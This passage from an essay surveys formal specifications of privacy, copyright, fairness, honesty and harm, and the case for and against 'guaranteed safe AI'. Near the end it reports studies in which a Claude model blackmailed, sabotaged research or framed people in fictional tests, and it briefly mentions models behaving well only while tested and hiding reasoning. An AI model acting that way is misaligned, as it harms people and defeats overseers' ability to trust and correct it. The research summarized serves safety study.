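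Golden data would close the gap that Warhol's pictures exposed, but somebody has to find every item that stems from Goldsmith's photograph. This should be easier than finding every message that reveals Alice's divorce, since published works have authors and dates, and a license can require the supplier to record what each work draws on. Cohen thinks it is feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and "hopeless" for the data behind a large general-purpose model. A developer could fine-tune an existing model on golden data, but the guarantee would not cover what the model had already learned.

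Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits having no good argument that people can avoid the influence of works they know, except that they seem to do so every day. The proof also relies on the law to define "substantial similarity" and "stems from", and holds whatever those definitions are.

Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule for who pays when copying occurs. The model's provider would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts could check this, and nobody would have to judge the user's conduct. This is a proposal about what the law should be, and current US law may hold users liable even for copying they could not have foreseen.

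### Equal precision against equal error rates

Researchers have proposed many formal definitions of fairness, and some contradict each other. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

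Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves that both findings can be true and that one largely explains the other. Four quantities describe how a tool performs for a group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend.
- Precision is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
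- The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.

Suppose the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, rated high risk (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Others rated high risk, at a precision of 0.8 | 100 | 40 |
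| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The third row follows from the second, because a precision of 0.8 means one wrong rating for every four correct ones. Repeating the steps with symbols gives Chouldechova's identity:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless precision is perfect. A designer can equalize the false positive rates only by making precision or miss rates unequal. The tool could lower Group A's false positive rate to 5% at the same precision by rating only 125 people in that group as high risk, 100 of them correctly, but its miss rate for the group would rise to 80%. Or the tool could wrongly rate another 120 people in Group B as high risk. The false positive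 rates would then match at 20%, but only half of Group B's high-risk ratings would be correct.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and miss rates were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The miss rate was lower for Black defendants, which raises the ratio further.

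The theorem doesn't determine which kind of equality matters. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and shows that the harm from unequal errors depends on how a court uses the score. If judges give everyone with a high-risk rating five months in jail and everyone else one month, people in Group A who would not have reoffended serve 0.6 months more on average than their counterparts in Group B. But federal officers use another score, the PCRA, to decide whom to help avoid further crime, so a false positive may bring someone extra support.

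The base rates in the identity also come from official records. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a tool could satisfy any of these criteria on the records and still be wrong about how people behaved.

### Similar people and similar treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from individuals instead of groups. They give examples in which equal rates between groups hide obvious unfairness. A company might, for instance, deliberately do business with the wrong members of a minority to prove a point. Their definition requires a decision procedure M to treat similar people similarly:

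D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 to 1, and D measures the difference between their chances of each outcome. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. Given d, a computer can efficiently find the procedure that best serves the lender within these limits.

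Differential privacy is a special case of this definition. Datasets take the place of people, the distance between two datasets is ε times the number of records in which they differ, and D compares probabilities by their ratio. A program can count differing records, but it can't determine how alike two loan applicants are until someone specifies which differences matter.

Dwork and colleagues leave the choice of measure to society. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They call justifying the measure's availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and their method works with any measure, good or bad. Suppose two university applicants have the same grades, but one also worked nights to support her family. A measure based on grades puts them at distance 0, so the university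 may not favor her. A measure that counts her circumstances might put them 0.3 apart, so the university may favor her. The university could prove that it had complied with whichever measure was used.

Later work reduces how much of the measure people have to write down. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) protects groups of similar people instead of every pair, and needs only a small random sample of the distances. But somebody still has to judge the sampled pairs, and people who disagree about working nights will judge them differently.

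### What the abstraction leaves out

Even an agreed definition applies only to what the designers modeled. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and workplaces, so treating it as a property of software is an "abstraction error". They describe five forms of this error, which they call traps.

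In the framing trap, designers fail to model people whose decisions affect the result. Suppose a risk tool is proven to have a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups, and its designers assume that judges detain everyone rated high-risk. If a judge releases half of the wrongly rated people in one group and none in the other, 5% of the harmless defendants in the first group are jailed, compared with 10% in the second. The proof about the tool is still valid, but it no longer describes what happens to defendants.

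A designer could add a model of the judge, but this leads to the portability trap. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, yet fitting a system more closely to one court makes it less suitable for another court or for a hiring department.

The formalism trap is closest to the problem with privacy norms. Selbst and colleagues argue that we can't use mathematics to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness. An employer screening résumés may tolerate false positives because interviews will follow, whereas in a criminal court a false positive can keep somebody in jail. They add that fairness is partly about procedure. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, and a definition based only on outcomes can't distinguish the two.

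Computer scientists have turned the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission into a definition of disparate impact. Under this rule, a hiring test is suspect if one group passes at less than 80% of another group's rate. In law, failing the rule is only the first step. The employer can then show that the test is related to the job, and the worker can reply that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

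These criticisms apply more strongly to calling software "fair" than to measuring what it does. Without the error rates ProPublica published, there would have been little evidence to argue about. Selbst and colleagues describe most of the technical work they criticize as excellent on its own terms.

### Fairness in language models

A risk score has one purpose and a known group of defendants. A general-purpose language model may help with hiring, medicine and fiction on the same day. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that the usual definitions don't extend to such a model:

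- Equal rates between groups require a population to measure, but the model's users and tasks have no natural boundary.
- Treating similar people similarly requires a measure of similarity for every task.
- Hiding sensitive attributes fails because text is full of them. If an editor removes "Portugal" from a story about a woman who grew up there, readers may not understand why she found it easy to travel in Brazil.

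An attribute can also be improper to use in one task and essential in another. A lender may have to ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know a patient's. Under contextual integrity, whether it is appropriate to share personal information also depends on the context.

The title is stronger than the argument supports. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new definitions might avoid the problems. They do show convincingly that a developer can't take a definition designed for lending, apply it once to a general model and call the model fair. They recommend evaluations for particular uses, and suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in context. The model would then have to judge what is fair, and its judgments would be unstable, as models' judgments about privacy already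 are.

Researchers can still write a group criterion for long answers. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) starts from a rule that some statistic of the model's answers may differ between two groups by at most a tolerance, also called ε. According to the paper, there is little agreement on how to set ε. A smaller tolerance isn't always fairer, because answers for the two groups should sometimes differ.

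*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) tests whether models recognize such cases. In one question, a shop bans employees from wearing head coverings. The shop can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law may require it to accommodate a hijab. A model that treats the two alike gets the answer wrong. The paper found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models treated any difference between groups as a fault.

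The new tests contain 16,000 questions in eight sets. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half the questions but not in the other half. One score is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly. The other is A/(A + F), where A is the number of correct distinctions in the first half and F is the number of mistaken distinctions in the second. A model that made 600 correct distinctions on 1,000 questions in the first half and 200 mistaken ones in the second would get 0.6 on the first score and 0.75 on the other.

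GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these. Instructing three larger models to be unbiased nearly always made them worse at recognizing legitimate differences. Some then gave wrong answers to factual questions they had previously answered correctly, such as whether women are overrepresented in an occupation. When instructed to pay more attention to differences, the models also drew distinctions where they shouldn't. All ten models in the study date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The older benchmarks are flawed whichever model is tested, because a benchmark that penalizes every distinction rewards the wrong answer about the hijab.

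Half of the question sets from Wang and colleagues concern facts, such as what the law permits. The other half take a position on a question of value, such as who should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues expect some users to reject these positions, and they advise against averaging the eight scores because the average would hide which values somebody had chosen.

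### What each definition takes as given

The privacy pattern does recur, although the missing judgment enters at a different place in each definition:

| Definition | What the mathematics fixes | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | How much one unit of data can change a result | The unit, ε, and who may know what |
| Near access-freeness | How far outputs may depart from a safe model's | The safe model, k, and which uses are lawful |
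| Clean-room protection | How much training can add to a blameless user's risk of copying | Which works stem from which, what counts as similar, and an acceptable risk |
| Equal precision or error rates | Which equalities can hold together | Which errors matter, and records worth trusting |
| Individual fairness | How far treatment may differ between two people | How similar the two people are |

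Chouldechova's theorem depends least on the right-hand column. It holds whichever errors a court cares about, because it only rules out a combination of fairness criteria. The positive guarantees depend more on what people supply, and a mistake there can make a guarantee useless. For example, if a regulator's measure puts every minority applicant at a distance of 1 from everyone else, a lender can refuse them all and still satisfy individual fairness.

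The definitions also differ in how well their guarantees hold when systems are used repeatedly or combined. Differential privacy lets an organization add up privacy losses across releases, and Cohen's definition covers a user's whole series of prompts. Near access-freeness, however, allows a new leak with each answer. Anthis and colleagues point out that combining two models with fairness guarantees can produce an unfair system.

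Failed guarantees are easier to compensate for in copyright than in privacy or fairness. The remaining copyright disputes are often about money, and courts already settle them after the fact, so a provider can promise to pay when a guarantee fails. Payment is much less help to a defendant who has already spent months in jail, or to Alice once her employer knows about the divorce.

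## What this implies for specifying other values

Many formal specifications fit one pattern. For every situation s in a model M of the world,

m(s, B) ≤ t

Here m is something a program can measure, B is what the rule protects, and t is the largest value allowed. In differential privacy, ignoring δ, m is how much one unit of data can change the probability of a result, B is the unit of privacy, and ε sets t. A proof shows that the inequality holds throughout M. To conclude that the system does no harm, we also need to know that M describes the real world well enough, and that whatever the rule permits is acceptable in every situation where the system might do it.

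Consider a robot that carries medicine around a hospital. Its engineers prove that it never moves faster than 1 meter per second when a person is within 2 meters. This specification can lack three things:

- **A variable on which the verdict depends.** If a patient's heart has stopped, the staff may want the robot to hurry past bystanders. The rule has no input for emergencies, so no single speed limit suits both an emergency and an ordinary delivery.
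- **The boundary of the thing protected.** A collision with a drip stand can injure the patient attached to it, but the engineers may have defined "person" as the body alone.
- **The standard that sets the threshold.** The engineers could have proved the same theorem for 2 meters per second, so the proof can't show that 1 is right.

A wet floor that doubles the robot's braking distance causes a different problem. The specification may be fine, but M is wrong.

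Alice's divorce involves all three gaps. A filter that processes only her sentence has no information about the recipient, Bob's messages fall outside her unit of data, and no theorem determines how much a stranger may learn about her.

Formal guarantees can still prevent norm-dependent harm. For example, an assistant that never sends a message can't reveal the divorce to anyone. A rule that lacks a relevant variable can't tell some situations apart, but it makes no mistakes among them if it always takes an action that is acceptable in all of them. If no such action exists, any rule without that variable will be wrong in some of them. This is why a filter that can only allow or block Alice's sentence must make errors. If it can also ask Alice, it may avoid most of them, but it has to interrupt her. Whether a value suits formal specification therefore depends largely on whether a safe action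 exists and what drawbacks it has.

### Rules that work without context

Suppose a charity's payment system releases money only after two of its five officers have signed with cryptographic keys. A programmer can prove that the software follows this rule, and the software can apply it without information about the payee or the purpose. The boundary is clear because the charity's own list of keys determines what counts as a signature. Refusing a payment usually does little harm, since the charity can send it the next day.

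The rule makes two people look at a payment before it is made, and they can consider everything the rule ignores, but it doesn't establish that the payment is proper. If each officer mistakenly approves 5% of fraudulent requests, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 0.25%. If the second officer signs whatever the first has signed, the rate is 5% again, even though the proof still holds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the main statement of the case for formal guarantees in AI safety, makes the same calculation for redundant components, also on the condition that their failures are independent.

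They list other tasks that don't need a complicated specification, such as building computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a set area or after a set time. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on AI agents in the physical world, likewise finds speed limits and geofences easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction. Even simple rules can do harm in unusual cases. A login rule could lock a doctor out of an unconscious patient's records, so many hospital systems have an emergency override.

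### Honesty and harm

Honesty depends less on the recipient than privacy does. If Alice's assistant invents a dental appointment, that is a lie whether it tells her lawyer or her employer. A program can also check the truth of some narrow kinds of statement, for example by confirming that a quotation appears word for word in the cited document.

The general rule "never say what you believe to be false" is much harder to formalize. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that rules about an AI system's beliefs require a reliable way to extract those beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands the system's internal workings. The three gaps also return:

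- A false sentence may be a line in a play that the user asked for, so the rule needs to know whether the sentence is an assertion.
- If Alice's assistant says only that she has "an appointment", the statement is true, but her employer may assume that she is ill. Someone has to decide whether honesty covers single sentences or the impression they leave.
- A model that is 90% sure of a film's release date can reasonably state it without a warning. The same confidence would be too low for the dose of a drug.

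Silence isn't always a safe action either, since a doctor can deceive a patient by leaving out a diagnosis.

For harm, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition based on causal models, which describe how some variables determine others and what would have happened if one had been different. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1. An event causes harm if it meets two conditions:

1. It led to an outcome with a utility below a default level.
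2. An alternative would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a pharmacy's AI system recommends an allergy pill that leaves a patient drowsy, with a utility of 0.6, when another pill would have left her alert, with a utility of 0.9. The system harmed her if the default is the usual standard of care, at 0.8, but not if the default is no treatment, at 0.4. The causal facts are the same in both cases. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the default depends on context and treat it as part of the model, so their definition requires a norm but doesn't supply one. They call the definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex model of the world is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

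### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems with three components:

1. A world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next.
2. A safety specification gives the AI system's behavior in that world model a score between 0 and 1.
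3. A verifier calculates the score or proves a bound on it, and people use the system only if the result is good enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing is inadequate where a failure could be catastrophic. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users still got around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might recognize a test and behave well only during it. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This example supports theory and safety margins more than it supports proof, though Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a sound bound on the probability of failure.

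A world model can be useful without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defense from within the group, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction can be correct without giving the exact temperature. For human behavior, which is much harder to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a range of actions and that the verifier check every one.

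The specification can also be cautious. According to the defense, scientists could guarantee that a virus won't infect people by comparing every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This rule would also block some helpful gene therapies, since it doesn't account for who wants the DNA or why. But a pandemic would be so much worse than a delayed therapy that rejection is tolerable in nearly every case.

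The focus on severe physical harm is therefore the proposal's greatest strength. People who disagree about what friends owe each other can still agree that the power grid should keep working. Formal specifications are also public in a way that a model's training isn't, so regulators and rival companies can read and dispute them, and can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Privacy systems fit roughly into the same scale:

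| Level | Kind of specification | Example from privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A chatbot with no privacy rules |
| 1 | Human judges' intuitions | Annotators who rate an assistant's messages |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | PrivacyChecker's instructions |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A ban on sending card numbers |
| 4 | Logic that relies on trained models to recognize human concepts | A rule about divorce, with a classifier to detect it |
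| 5 | Parts written by AI and audited by people | PIMENTO's database views, if staff checked each one |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | The translation of HIPAA into logic |
| 7 | Everything people might want in every context | None |

The later defense recommends guaranteed safe AI for fields that scientists understand well, such as the control of electrical grids and supply chains, and doesn't claim that the approach will reach level 7. For chatbots, it concedes that formally specifying safety "seems intractable", because natural language is so open-ended. On this point, the supporters of formal guarantees largely agree with the critics of differential privacy for text.

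### What the critics say

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs are unlikely to soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. One of his examples is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers could guarantee that the program would run as designed, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

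Errors in the world model also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most p, a property proven for n steps has at least a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of holding in reality. With p at 0.1%, that minimum is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

One defense of formal guarantees is that a guarantee over a short period can be enough. If a system has an advanced controller and a simpler backup, engineers need to prove only that the advanced controller will keep the system, for the next two steps or so, in states from which the backup can recover. This works for a robot that can slow down, but it wouldn't help Alice, because no backup can undo her employer's having read an email.

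In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model and a specification don't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the effort working out which threats matter. Supporters answer that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. Writing them down is an advantage if people can read and check the result. A hospital's managers could probably review a model of their corridors, but a model of how their patients' friends and employers behave would be far harder to check.

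Recent reviews suggest that writing the specification is the weakest step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that formulas translated from ordinary language into logic are usually well-formed but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a formula gives false assurance. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes RoboGuard, which uses a trusted language model to translate safety rules into temporal logic, then corrects a robot's plan to comply with those rules, even if the plan is malicious. As with PIMENTO, the guarantee depends on the language model's translation.

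The survey also reports a study in which agents that carry out transactions did not reliably complete their tasks safely, even when most individually unsafe actions were blocked. This weakens the assumption that refusing is safe. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's old insurance and then be unable to buy the new policy because a rule blocks the payment.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, but also gives an example of where that approach might reach its limits. Physicists can typically program an algorithm they have discovered for steering a rocket, but not the process they use to recognize their own mothers. Noticing that a remark would betray a friend seems closer to recognizing one's mother.

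### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs was a strong objection to formal methods. AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of hard theorems and of properties of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

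The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs, but not all possible ones, to see whether it fails. The researchers turned each test into the claim that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail, and Claude proved it. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

Memory errors and crashes are convenient targets because they are unwanted in almost any program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break a program's implicit rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop's software might run smoothly while refunding the same order twice, and only the shop's rules make the second refund a mistake. The two kinds of bug differ in the same way as a card number, which a filter can nearly always block,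 and news of a divorce, which is harmful to share only in some contexts. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best, but a model looking for a broken rule still has to infer what the rule was.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, specification and modeling become the bottleneck. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the survey of 38 studies supports it.

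AI can also make specifications easier to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticize them and find cases where two candidates give different results. Alice's employer could compare two draft rules for an office assistant and learn that they differ on whether the benefits office may know about a divorce. This would help a lot, since people often discover what they want by looking at examples. The employer and its staff would still have to decide which answer was right.

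### Open texture, incomplete contracts and social roles

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why rules leave such decisions open. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of general terms "open texture". Better definitions can't remove all of it, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. In this example, nobody has had to choose between quiet in the park and the children's fun until the toy car appears.

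An engineer can add a missing variable, such as the recipient, to a privacy rule because people already have views about what lawyers and employers should be told. But if Hart is right, some verdicts don't exist until somebody faces the case, so the engineer has no existing judgment to encode. For example, people haven't yet settled when they should tell colleagues that AI wrote a document.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected in 1958 that even the clear cases depend on purpose. A working military truck that veterans want to mount in the park as a memorial is plainly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule was meant to exclude it. Hart accepted that firm rules work well for acts so important to us that few circumstances change our view of them, such as killing a human being. Both points help explain why the strongest candidates for formal AI safety rules concern disasters.

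Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compare the goal that designers give an AI system with an employment contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock over a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around it, even if her contract never mentioned vases, because she knows what her employer, her colleagues and a court would think if she broke it. Contracts can be short because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need something similar, including the ability to predict how a community would judge an action.

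They also draw on a finding from economics that strongly rewarding work an employer can measure draws effort away from work it can't. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that proxies for harm can be reliable in normal use but fail once a system optimizes for them. A precise but incomplete specification can therefore do more damage than a vague one if a capable system pursues it hard. In a small example, the keyword reward gave full marks to an email that revealed a relative's illness, as long as it avoided the word "uncle".

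*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should be able to agree on those standards. This resembles Nissenbaum's view that a doctor's duties come from the purposes of healthcare. A role also supplies some of the missing context. A payroll clerk, for example, has far fewer proper reasons to discuss a divorce than a friend does. Roles are harder to apply to Alice's assistant, which has several at once because it handles her health questions, her work calendar and her messages to Bob.

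Zhi-Xuan is also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the two proposals are compatible. People could negotiate the standards for a role, and engineers could then prove compliance with whichever parts are definite enough. Hart's argument and the comparison with contracts leave room for formal rules, but they show why such rules need a court, a manager or some other judge in unforeseen cases.

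### Training on reasons

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies mainly on judgment. In January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) set out the values and behavior the company intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses the document in training. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Prohibitions suit those cases because a model can obey any number of them at once by refusing.

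Experiments by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, support the emphasis on reasons. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained versions of it on different data:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
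| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more explanation of the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of such explained examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data least resembles the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about an AI's own temptations, and it led to the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment of misbehavior. Training on situations like the test improved the test score without reducing misconduct in such broader assessments, which could make a model look safer than it is.

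The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Claude produced the advice by writing a first answer and then revising it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that revision, the misconduct rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

These are good results, but they concern blackmail, which nearly everyone agrees is wrong. The experiments show that reasons can help a model act on a clear norm in an unfamiliar setting, not that the model would judge correctly whether Bob may tell a worried friend about Alice's divorce.

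Examples alone also leave a value underspecified. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on many cases where it leaves a user's divorce out of messages to their employer. The assistant might learn to respect the user's wishes, or never to mention family matters at work. These lessons conflict when Alice asks it to tell the benefits office at work about her divorce. Similarly, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing different statements of intended values, then gave them identical further training, and the models could end up with different values. Dalrymple and colleagues report the same kind of ambiguity in methods that infer people's goals from data, where even unlimited data often fits several goals equally well. Written reasons can help select among the possibilities, though the developer still chooses which reasons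 to write.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was cautious about how far such training reaches. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training failed outside the situations they covered. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. So if Alice's assistant explains why it told her manager about the divorce, its explanation may leave out what actually led to the decision.

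Claude learns both the constitution's firm rules and its reasons through training, so neither guarantees how it will behave. Nobody has proved that Claude will obey a rule for every prompt, however absolute the wording. If a charity needs certainty that no payment leaves without two signatures, it should enforce that rule in the payment system, where an assistant that misjudges the situation can't override it.
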